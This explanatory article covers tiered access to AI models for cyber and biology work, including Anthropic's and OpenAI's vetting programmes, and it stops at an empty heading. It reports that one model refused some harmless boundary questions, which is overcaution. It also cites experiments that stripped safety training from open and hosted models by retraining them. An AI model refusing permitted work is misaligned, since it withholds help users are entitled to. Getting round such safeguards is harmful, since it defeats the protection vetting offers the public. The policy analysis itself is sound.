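# Operator-tier licensing for large AI models: consumer-grade and qualified-operator access

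## What operator-tier licensing means

Operator-tier licensing lets everyone use a restricted version of an AI model and lets people or organisations that meet set conditions use a fuller one. The conditions can come from a developer's contract or from the law. Most of the working examples date from 2026 and concern computer security, where attackers and defenders often need to ask a model the same thing.

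Suphi Cankurt ran into one of these schemes that spring. Cankurt works at SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, and runs a website on security tools on the side, according to the site's page *About AppSec Santa*. Cankurt was analyzing a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm that had hijacked a package from the password manager Bitwarden and searched infected machines for logins to AI coding assistants. When Cankurt asked one of those assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code, to explain how the malicious install script stole credentials, it refused and linked to an application form. Cankurt applied at noon, naming a one-person research practice and citing published write-ups of the worm, and had approval at 3:27 that afternoon. Claude Code then gave a full technical answer to the same question. This account is an anecdote from Cankurt's own newsletter, AppSec Santa (2026), and Cankurt reconstructed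 the prompt from memory.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) offers a tidier comparison, in which the model and prompt stay the same and only the user's level of permission changes. The prompt asked GPT-5.5 for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used library for building web pages. On an ordinary account, either an automatic filter flagged the chat or the model declined and offered something safer, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For an approved user, the model wrote a deliberately vulnerable server, the exploit and a set of notes. OpenAI picked the example to explain its own programme, so it is weak evidence of how often approval makes a difference.

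*Consumer-grade access* is use of a model with its standard restrictions, open to anyone who accepts the ordinary terms. A *qualified operator* is a person or organisation approved to use capabilities that ordinary users cannot, and an *operator licence* is the permission they hold. An *access tier* is a level of permission that sets which models a user may use, for which tasks, and under what conditions. A *trusted access programme* is a developer's scheme for vetting users and loosening restrictions for those it approves.

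The term "consumer-grade" is slightly misleading because it covers any customer who has not been vetted for more access, including a bank with a large enterprise contract. OpenAI tells customers that "a commercial agreement or purchase alone does not guarantee access" to its security programme. Anthropic does require customers to pay before they can apply. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) excludes users on the free plan and limits applications for the upper tiers to enterprise customers and those who connect their own software to the model. An independent researcher on an ordinary paid subscription can still hold an operator licence.

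### Three meanings of "operator"

AI developers already use "operator" to mean something else. In presenting the constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic distinguishes end users from "the operators who build on our API". An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send requests to a model. A travel company that puts a Claude chatbot on its website is an operator in this sense, and it can do so without anyone checking its staff or loosening any restrictions on the model. The constitution covers Anthropic's "mainline, general-access Claude models".

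Lawmakers are more often concerned with the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, often on other people. A typical example is the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), a proposal by US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, archived by AGORA. It would require companies deploying AI in high-risk or consequential situations to give notice when the AI makes decisions about someone, and the person affected could ask for human review. These duties follow from what the company does to others, so they would apply however restricted its model was.

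In operator-tier licensing, the operator is the vetted user of restricted capabilities. A single security firm can be an operator in three senses if it sells a product that runs on Claude, screens job applicants with AI, and employs testers who are approved to write exploits. The testers' approval does not cover the firm's other roles. OpenAI forbids approved organisations to extend their access to customers or to products that customers use, and Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product. So a firm that is an operator in the developers' usual sense may still have no right to give its customers the capabilities its own staff can use.

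### Permission by contract, permission by law

Every operator licence described so far is a contract. The nearest thing to a licence document is Anthropic's September 2026 email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* The email lifts the default blocks on basic penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), red teaming (simulated attacks) and bug-bounty work. The permission covers only the uses the applicant described and applies to one account number, so a team that works from several accounts must apply for each. Anthropic continues to monitor the account and may narrow or revoke the permission if the activity goes beyond those uses. Ransomware development, mass data theft and the infrastructure for controlling hacked machines stay blocked.

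A public permit, by contrast, would be created by statute and granted by an authority outside the company. Anyone who used the capability without one would break the law, regardless of what terms they had signed. Applicants would also usually have some legal route to challenge a refusal. Under Anthropic's programme, an unsuccessful applicant can try again after seven days, and the company may withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees violations of its policies. The two forms already overlap somewhat, since Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government, but the applicant still accepts Anthropic's terms and the licence remains contractual.

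An operator licence also differs from a licence to develop a model. In the policy debate of 2023, "AI licensing" meant government permission to build or release advanced models. An operator licence applies to a model that already exists and determines who may use which parts of it. A developer can therefore give a few hundred vetted teams a capability that it would never offer to everyone.

### Why the developer has to keep hold of the model

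A *dual-use capability* is an ability that serves both protective and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* gives penetration testing, vulnerability research and malware analysis as examples of defensive work whose techniques can also do damage. Developers limit such capabilities with *safeguards*: refusals trained into the model, automatic filters that scan requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts. In Cankurt's case the filter had only the text of the request, and a request to trace how a worm steals credentials looks the same whether it comes from someone writing a detection rule or someone writing a new worm. Vetting gives the developer the missing information about who is asking and why.

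Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, worked through much of this logic in *Structured Access* (2022), before the present programmes existed. He argued that a developer cannot solve the problem by publishing some parts of a system and holding back others, because technical know-how has many applications and no amount of it lets a user achieve only the good ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could either get no text from it or find a substitute for the missing code and get all of its replies, including the offensive ones.

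Shevlane's alternative was to let people use the tool without giving them the means to copy it. This requires two kinds of control. *Use controls* govern who may do what with the system. Some are built into the software, and others are procedural. A developer that does not want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and reject those who plan to diagnose patients. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from escaping those limits by altering the system or building another. An operator licence is a procedural use control, and it has little effect if the user can avoid it by running a private copy.

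For this reason, the distinction between hosted and open-weight models matters throughout the subject. A *hosted model* stays on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and users send it requests. The developer can monitor how they use it, cap the number of requests, repair a safeguard or close an account. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an *open-weight model* and run it without the developer's involvement. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. In another experiment they cite, researchers removed a hosted model's protections through the service that let customers retrain it, but a host can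 detect such an attack and cut off the customer.

A free download does not mean that everyone can run the model. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguished a model's release from practical access to it, and estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. That cost excludes people according to their budget, so a well-funded criminal group can run the model more easily than a volunteer who maintains open-source software. Small models need much less hardware, and the same study noted that a compact version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer.

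### From structured access to vetted users

Shevlane called controlled use of a hosted system *structured access*. The early example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI opened to approved users in 2020. OpenAI sorted applications by risk. It generally allowed extracting keywords from a passage, banned spam, and judged tools for writing social media posts case by case. Most of these rules concerned what the model was used for. Shevlane mentioned only in passing that a developer "could offer tiered access for different types of actors", which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic built four years later.

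Shevlane also answered the obvious objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that run it. He argued that an open release does not spread power in the sense that matters, because it lets each user do as they like with the technology but gives nobody a say over how others use it. He added that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on who gets which capability, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. The first argument seems right. The second is only a possibility, and the objection largely stands as long as a licence depends on a company's discretion.

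Microsoft introduced a commercial version in the same year. Microsoft (2022) announced that from 21 June customers would need to register and get approval before using certain features of its cloud services, including identifying people by their faces, recognising speakers and creating synthetic voices. Existing users of facial recognition had a year to apply, and Microsoft presented the policy as an extra layer of scrutiny on a sensitive technology. By mid-2025 these Limited Access services had several rules that the security programmes now share. Microsoft restricted each customer to the use selected at registration, and it rejected forms sent from personal email addresses. The list of Limited Access services had also grown to include modified content filters and modified abuse monitoring for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, so customers could apply for looser safeguards as well as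 for features.

Meanwhile, public debate turned to licensing developers. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US senators that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold (The Washington Times, 2023). Microsoft backed a new agency to license "highly capable" models. Axios reported that July that Microsoft wanted to use computing power as a stopgap measure of capability because there was no settled definition of "highly capable". It also reported experts' objection that more computing does not always mean more risk.

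The framework Blumenthal and Hawley published in September would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit it. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) identified three stages at which a government could require a licence: acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it. Under that scheme, Microsoft might need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI might need one to train a model in them and another to offer it to customers, who would not need a licence.

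Much of the opposition concerned which developers could survive under licensing. Stability AI, which released open models, feared that only a handful of firms could meet the requirements. Others expected open-source projects to suffer first, because a licence presupposes a single party in control. IBM called licensing "an enormous obstacle" and, like Google, preferred to rely on existing agencies that knew their own sectors. Hawley shared some of the worry and said that a regime only the biggest companies could satisfy would defeat its purpose. According to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), Anna Lenhart, a researcher who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, doubted that one body could hold expertise on everything from self-driving cars to housing. The framework remained a proposal. Like the framework, a later bill by the same two senators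 is aimed at developers. It would require advanced developers to submit systems for testing before deployment, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

The companies began vetting users on their own initiative, and quickly. OpenAI opened a pilot on 5 February, alongside a coding model it described as its most capable yet at security work (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). On 7 April Anthropic gave a group of large technology and security firms a preview of its unreleased Claude Mythos (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its...*, 2026). Nine days later it released a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.7, to the general public with the filters that stopped Cankurt, and said that what it learned from them would help towards a broad release of models like Mythos. In August Anthropic announced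 plans to expand the verification programme (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026), and in October it replaced its single level of approval with three. By then OpenAI had two levels above its standard one.

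## How capabilities are divided into tiers

OpenAI mostly creates access tiers by giving some customers models that refuse fewer requests. Anthropic gives every approved customer the same models but varies the work they may do with them. A developer can also offer a capability only inside a finished product, or limit how much the model does before a person checks its work. In practice, both companies mix these methods.

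### Four ways to draw the line

A separate model is the easiest division to enforce, because a customer either has access to it or does not. OpenAI trains a version of its general model to refuse fewer security requests and releases it only to approved customers. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026, it did not expect the model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only to refuse less. The extra training matters because the model itself does much of the refusing, which filter settings can't change. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model of that summer, completed 1.5% of a set of requests such as bypassing logins or chaining exploits together, and 2.0% without its automatic filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from it, completed 95.0%. OpenAI wrote the test and filled it with advanced scenarios,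 so the 2.0% is a poor guide to how the general model handles everyday work like malware analysis. OpenAI recommends the general model without the filters for that work.

A specialised model can also be worse at part of the job. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on a hard exploit-writing test that capped each attempt at 300 turns, although the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the cap. The developer has to repeat the training for each generation, and customers have to switch models when the developer retires older ones. For example, OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027.

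Loosening the safeguards on a general model avoids most of that. Customers keep the model they already use, and the developer can choose how narrow to make the change. Anthropic adjusts only its cyber filters, so an approved penetration tester has the same biology safeguards as anyone else. OpenAI lets approved customers choose the looser safeguards for each request. In Codex, its coding app, this option is off by default, so an approved engineer building a web page works under ordinary safeguards unless they turn it on. The weakness, as seen in OpenAI's figures, is that the model still refuses whatever it learned to refuse in training. The filters are also imprecise, and Anthropic warns approved customers that the filters may still block work their tier allows.

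A list of permitted tasks is easier for customers to understand than a filter setting. Anthropic's tiers resemble job descriptions, so a security manager can match people to them. Anthropic suggests giving the top tier to the small group whose work the middle tier still blocks, the middle tier to testers, the lowest tier to other security staff and some developers, and no access to everyone else. But the tasks overlap. Anthropic puts "vulnerability triage and validation" in its lowest tier and "exploit development" in the next one up, and a common way to validate a vulnerability is to write an exploit and see whether it works. A person or a filter has to decide which of the two tasks a user is doing. Many of the tasks must also be "authorised", and a model usually can't tell whether a system's owner agreed to a test.

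The developer can instead restrict the product through which people reach the model. Anthropic lets approved firms apply to serve clients in two ways. In a *managed service*, the firm's own staff use Claude, and the client receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed. In a *constrained product*, clients use a defensive tool that the firm has built, but they cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which clients can prompt the model freely. OpenAI generally bans passing access to customers, but TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a partner programme that lets approved companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build the capabilities into their own products. Such arrangements can help organisations without their own security testers. They depend on the intermediary's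 engineering, because a product that passes a client's text straight to the model gives the client some chance to steer it.

Limits on autonomy are the least developed of these methods. In August, OpenAI urged but did not require its approved customers to switch Codex from full-access mode to one that reviews risky actions before they happen. A customer who reaches a model through an API can also write a short program that feeds the model's output back to it and keeps it running for hours. So a limit on autonomy works only if the model or the customer follows it. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's announcement of its newest specialised model, describes training the model to stay "within the scope that researchers set".

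### The tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table shows the tiers as of late 2026. Anthropic's version dates from October. OpenAI calls its security programme Daybreak and its two upper levels Blue and Red.

| Tier | Work it is meant for | What changes | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, checking reported flaws | Looser cyber safeguards on Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Organisations and individuals; no default limit on users |
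| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, building offensive tools, writing exploits | Same models, looser safeguards | Organisations only; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques | Same models, loosest safeguards | Organisations only; up to 25 users |
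| OpenAI: Standard | Threat modelling, secure code review, patching, general defence | Standard safeguards on every general model; no Cyber models | No approval needed |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Sorting and checking flaws, malware analysis, detection engineering, incident response, testing patches | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | Individuals and organisations |
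| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research | Fewer refusals also from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol; access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, and to GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | Organisations only, apart from some individual exceptions |

OpenAI's tiers depend partly on the customer's employer. According to OpenAI, a user with only Blue enabled still gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra if their organisation has Red approval. A freelancer with Blue gets standard safeguards on all three. OpenAI relaxes safeguards on the two GPT-6.2 models only when the organisation has Red approval and the user has enabled Red for that request.

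Anthropic has no named tier for unapproved customers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work", but these customers can still have Claude review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. Even the top tier prohibits some activities, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage and election interference. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the top tier. Anthropic considers Defense Access enough for most such operators, because they are usually protecting systems such as power grids and don't need to attack them.

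Google and Microsoft cloud customers can use all three tiers of Anthropic's scheme once they link a cloud account and Anthropic approves them. Microsoft's own Limited Access services resemble these schemes more closely, since modifying the content filter in effect provides the same model with looser safeguards.

### How the tiers grew

In February 2026, OpenAI let individuals verify their identity automatically in return for fewer refusals, and gave a limited set of organisations more permissive models. That April, it added further levels, with a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, at the top, and aimed to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview more tightly, to about 40 organisations at the time, because it considered the model too dangerous for wide release (Axios, *OpenAI opens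 powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026).

By May, OpenAI had settled on three levels of access: standard GPT-5.5 for general users, GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for approved defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for a small group protecting critical infrastructure. In August it renamed the upper two Blue and Red. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, but it also trained that month's new version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to be better at finding unknown flaws and developing exploits, so the top level now gave customers a more capable model for some tasks as well as fewer refusals.

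OpenAI's August announcement offered both tiers to approved individuals, but individuals can no longer apply for Red. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes as an Astra model. It required Red customers to get separate approval for the model. This makes four levels of permission, though OpenAI has named only three.

For six months, Anthropic kept Mythos in Project Glasswing, a separate programme for organisations that secure critical software, while its verification programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models. The October tiers included Mythos even at the lowest level. On paper, at least, individual researchers gained access to a stronger model but lost permission to do basic penetration testing and red teaming. The September approval email covered both activities, but they now fall under Red Team Access, for which individuals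 cannot apply.

### One request at each level

OpenAI's May comparison shows which requests each tier allowed at that time. GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user's request for a working exploit for the published flaw in React, but complied when an approved user asked. OpenAI then asked for a test of that exploit against a live website, for which the prompt gave a placeholder address. GPT-5.5 refused even the approved user, but offered to check whether systems the user owned were exposed, help plan the upgrades, and draft a test that stopped short of exploitation. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted the request, built the tool, and ran it successfully on the deliberately vulnerable test server.

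In May, the boundary between the approved levels separated writing an exploit from using it against somebody's machine. This was sensible, because a defender can learn a great deal from an exploit that never leaves a test server. But nothing in the prompt showed that the user had permission to attack the site, and the published exchange doesn't show GPT-5.5-Cyber checking. OpenAI relied on its vetting of the customer instead of evidence about the particular target.

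Anthropic's lists divide the same work a little differently. The live test would count as penetration testing and need Red Team Access, or Specialized Access if the target helped to run a power grid. The exploit might count as validation under Defense Access or as exploit development, depending on how Anthropic's filters classify the request.

A second comparison, from August, shows that models in the same tier can allow different things. OpenAI asked several models for code to bypass a Mac's protection of stored passwords. GPT-5.6 Sol refused both with and without its filters. Of the two Daybreak Red models, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. On OpenAI's wider test of advanced requests, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

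### Proposed rules for any capability

These tiers developed around one field and two companies' products. There are also proposals for general rules, which can fairly be tested against the schemes already in use.

The most formal tier scheme is Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model, which has tiers for learning, exploration and full-scale frontier AI. Learning systems are deliberately limited, and anyone may download them anonymously. Exploration systems serve researchers and businesses, who face more checks on identity and use as capability rises. Frontier systems stay on controlled servers, where vetted organisations may use them for vetted purposes and each use is recorded.

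Toh and Jain assign a system to a tier by rating it from 1 to 3 on four axes:

- *Capability*, which they estimate from training compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities. The last of these should count most at the frontier boundary.
- *Autonomy*, on a scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the frontier tier.
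- *Domain consequence*, which is higher for systems that work in fields such as biological design, defence or financial markets.
- *Usage and safety*, which combines the developer's declared purpose with evidence of how safely the system behaves.

A system's tier is its highest rating on four axes: capability, autonomy, domain, and usage and safety. A tutoring program rated 3 for autonomy and 1 on the other axes is therefore a tier 3 system. This rule stops a developer from getting a dangerous system into the open tier by calling it educational, but a single inflated rating can also restrict access to a harmless system.

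A second formula, X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), limits the breadth of access, X, which runs from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous download). B is the broadest access permissible given capability (C), autonomy (A), domain consequence (D), and usage and safety (S). B must never rise as capability, autonomy or consequence increases, and must never fall as demonstrated safety improves. But S covers both the declared purpose and the evidence of safety. A riskier purpose is supposed to raise the tier and so restrict access, while better evidence of safety is supposed to widen it, so a regulator would have to split S into two variables before using the formula.

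A bigger difficulty is that Toh and Jain classify whole systems, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI vary what one system will do for different users. GPT-6.2 Astra would presumably rate a 3 on capability and so fall in the frontier tier, which is reserved for vetted organisations and purposes, yet OpenAI offers it with standard safeguards to people it has never vetted. Read literally, the rule would take the strongest models away from the general public. A regulator could avoid this by treating the filtered and unfiltered versions as two systems, which is close to what the companies already do, but the reliability of the lower rating would then depend on how well the filters work.

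*Differential access* is a strategy for giving defenders an advantage over attackers, with three levels of access based on risk. *Promote access* is for low-risk capabilities, which the developer releases openly and may subsidise or train defenders to use. *Manage access* is for medium-risk capabilities, which go to vetted users with controls on what they can do. *Deny by default* restricts the most dangerous capabilities to a few carefully chosen defenders. Even then, the developer is supposed to look for ways to benefit other defenders, because attackers may steal a similar model or build their own while those defenders go without.

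The developer chooses a setting by judging how capable the model is, how securely the defender can handle that capability, and how much damage an attack on the defender would do to everyone else. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a capability scale that runs from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. A model's highest score in any area sets its overall rating, so a model that rates 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. An operating-system maker scores highly on both defender criteria and might get a model with almost no safeguards. A small security firm might get help with a proof-of-concept exploit but not with an attack plan for a named target. OpenAI's models had nearly the same limit in May.

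This fits the working schemes better than Toh and Jain's rule does because it takes the user into account, but it gives a less clear answer when the two judgements about a defender conflict. A hospital or water company matters a great deal and may have hardly any security staff. It would remain exposed without any access, but a raw exploit-writing model could make things worse. The proposed solution is for a capable provider to use the model on its behalf, much as in Anthropic's managed services.

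Biology may allow a cleaner division, by the content of the question. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents 542 questions in three sets, written with the help of 15 specialists. The most dangerous set has 249 questions, on subjects such as obtaining dangerous pathogens or evading DNA suppliers' checks. Developers would leave this material out of training data and refuse it to everyone except specially vetted researchers testing whether the removal had worked. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could get answers to another 149 questions, on dual-use biomedical research. Any user should get answers to the remaining 144, which are harmless, though some are deliberately close to the boundary.

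Biology differs from security mainly in its most dangerous capabilities. Defenders need exploits to test their own systems, so a developer cannot remove that knowledge from a model without hurting them. Marshall and colleagues argue that the most dangerous biology is a tiny part of the field, and that research would lose little without it. If they are right, developers can exclude that knowledge during training and do not need to vet operators for it.

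Developers currently enforce that boundary very unevenly. Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models every question ten times and measured how often each refused questions from the two restricted sets. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and most of the ones it refused were near the boundary. The same theme accounted for 42–45% of the restricted questions that the four strictest models answered. The scores measure whether a model gave the substance of what the user wanted, not whether the answer was accurate or useful to an attacker.

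The experiment also leaves the middle tier untested, because every model answered as it would for the general public and none had a setting for verified scientists. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that such a setting would be difficult to run, since people can share credentials and verifying someone's identity does not establish their intent. They also found that DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions, so a strict tier at one developer may do little to stop someone willing to try another developer's model.

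### Who sets the thresholds, and what happens when models improve

Developers currently set most of the tiers. OpenAI rates its models against its Preparedness Framework, a company policy that defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability. It rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High and released it to Red customers. Days earlier, it had delayed the model that became GPT-6 Astra after safety tests found critical hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Governments have some influence. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to evaluate its abilities and safeguards, though the company still decides a model's tier after such an evaluation. The US government also now has a classified threshold of its own.

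OpenAI wants to base these decisions on objective criteria, and has written that it does not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Identity checks can be fairly objective, but they cannot settle whether to loosen restrictions for Blue customers on GPT-6 Sol and not on GPT-6.2 Sol.

Toh and Jain want an independent international standards body to define the tiers and publish the criteria and evidence each one requires. They think developers act quickly but lack outside verification, and that statutory thresholds are slow and coarse despite their authority. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but that number becomes less informative as developers learn to get more capability from the same computing. A standards body seems better than self-assessment, but the proposed boundary between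 the upper two tiers relies on capability thresholds "in existing developer frameworks", so the body would start with thresholds that the companies set themselves.

Any division between tiers becomes harder to maintain as models improve, and OpenAI has responded in several ways. It has moved some tasks to lower tiers. In April, help with reverse-engineering compiled software was a selling point of GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was for customers in the highest tiers. By May, GPT-5.5 offered it to every approved defender. OpenAI has also kept Blue customers' permissions much the same without extending them to its best models, so these customers get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from its two successors. For GPT-6 Cyber, it added another approval requirement.

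The wording of a tier can change as well. In mid-2026 OpenAI named exploit development and penetration testing among the uses of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Its current description of Red, "advanced, authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research", gives the company more room to interpret. The model behind a tier can also change. OpenAI's developer page, *Daybreak Red*, gives a model name ending in "latest" that currently points to GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI switches that name to a newer model, a firm whose tools use the name will get different behaviour without applying for anything.

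A model's safeguards can change even when its name stays the same. Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models in July, weeks after the first run. The refusal rate on the restricted questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for xAI's Grok 4.20. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. A regulator who had approved any of the other three for public use in the spring would have been relying on outdated results by July.

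Anthropic keeps a customer's permitted tasks the same when new models come out. In its October announcement, it promised approved customers access to new models as they were released, so they do not have to reapply every few months. A decision about one model therefore also applies to stronger ones, unless Anthropic narrows the permission. For example, teams that Anthropic vetted when Mythos 5.1 was the newest model in the programme can now use Mythos 5.2.

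## Who qualifies as an operator

Approved customers keep their permissions when stronger models arrive, so the decision to approve them is important. The developer wants to predict what applicants will do, but can only look at who they are and what they have done. Current schemes test some mix of identity, institution, competence, purpose and ability to keep the access secure.

### What each test can show

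Identity is the easiest thing to check. Anthropic asks individual applicants for a physical passport, driving licence or similar card, and may also ask for a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check run by Persona, an identity-verification company. These checks don't predict much about conduct, since someone planning a first offence can have a valid passport. But they give the developer a name to report, and should make it harder for a banned user to return with a new account.

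An institution has managers who might notice misuse and a reputation to lose. Anthropic accepts audit certificates and entries in public registers as evidence, and prefers sources it can check independently. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But this evidence describes the organisation as a whole. A bank's certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, provides very little information about the tester who will use the model.

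Certifications such as OSCP and GPEN show that someone can break into systems, but a criminal may also have that skill. A credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws, shows competence and is also some evidence of restraint, because the flaw reached the public record under the finder's name when they could have sold or used it. Competent operators are also less likely to cause accidents, such as knocking a live system offline during a test.

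The purpose test is the easiest to cheat because applicants describe their purpose in their own words. OpenAI's biology programme asks for a purpose that fits the institution's mission, which would catch an obvious mismatch, such as a marketing agency with questions about viruses. The description is probably more useful after approval, when the developer can compare it with how the account is used.

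The final test is security, because even an honest customer can have a password stolen. Applicants to Anthropic must attest that they have controls such as multi-factor login, and the upper tiers also require background checks on staff. This test bears most directly on the future, because a control that stops a thief today will probably stop one next month. But an attestation is only the applicant's word, and these controls don't prevent misuse by the account's owner.

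### Anthropic's evidence rules

For Defense Access, Anthropic asks for identity or business verification, a description of the applicant's security work and the security attestation, but not proof of skill. Red Team Access, which covers penetration testing and exploit writing, requires evidence that varies by type of applicant.

| Applicant | Evidence Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of the organisation's security programme; the testing team's name, lead and approximate headcount; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and one proof of skill (certified members, public research or talks, or a redacted test report) |
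| Government red team | The same, without the proof of a security programme |
| Established testing firm | One of these in the firm's own name: authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of the incident-response forum FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | All of these: business registration at least one year old; public information about its testing services; at least two testers with offensive security certifications; and proof of client work within the past year, such as a reference or a redacted statement of work or test report |
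| Individual | Not eligible for Red Team Access; can get Defense Access with photo ID and a description of the work |

An in-house team can prove its employer's security programme with the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an auditor's SOC 2 Type II report, or a paid bug-bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The bug-bounty programme is better evidence of how a company treats security than the annual report. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead use a security obligation that applies to their sector, but they also need to show that they are listed in the sector's registry.

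The confirmation that someone approves each test is the only listed item that concerns the targets. It partly makes up for the fact that the model cannot check for consent. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams for this confirmation but does not list it for testing firms, whose business is attacking other people's systems. A firm's statement of work may show that one past client gave permission.

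The one-year rule for small firms stops someone from registering a shell company and applying immediately. An attacker could wait out the year, but would also need two certified testers and some sign of real client work. The rule doesn't apply to a firm with a recent CVE credit, and Anthropic does not say how serious the flaw must have been. On paper, a single minor credit can therefore replace all four requirements for a small firm.

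Applicants for Specialized Access, the top tier, must show that they have authority to test critical systems and must list the work they can't do with Red Team Access. The list is a sensible requirement because it makes applicants justify the extra permission as well as their own good standing.

Meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval. In October 2026 Anthropic gave several reasons why it might turn an organisation away:

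- *The nature of the work.* The programme is for defence, so an organisation whose main business is something else may not be eligible.
- *Verification.* Anthropic must be able to confirm who the organisation is and what it does.
- *The operating environment.* Anthropic considers the local law, the risk that someone diverts the capability, and the risk that somebody compels the organisation to give access.
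- *The final customer.* Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they pass on or repurpose the capability.
- *The tier.* Requirements rise with the level of access.

This is stricter than Anthropic's approach to ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) focuses on how people use its products and does not exclude any industry as such. For an operator licence, an applicant's line of business and client list can count against it even if it has broken no rule. One argument for this is that Anthropic can monitor what an approved tester asks but can't track an exploit after the tester gives it to a police force or an army. Still, the reasons are broad enough to cover many refusals, and better evidence won't help a firm that is refused because of its country's laws. Anthropic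 has since rewritten the page, and the newer version explains what evidence to prepare but doesn't list these reasons.

### OpenAI's criteria

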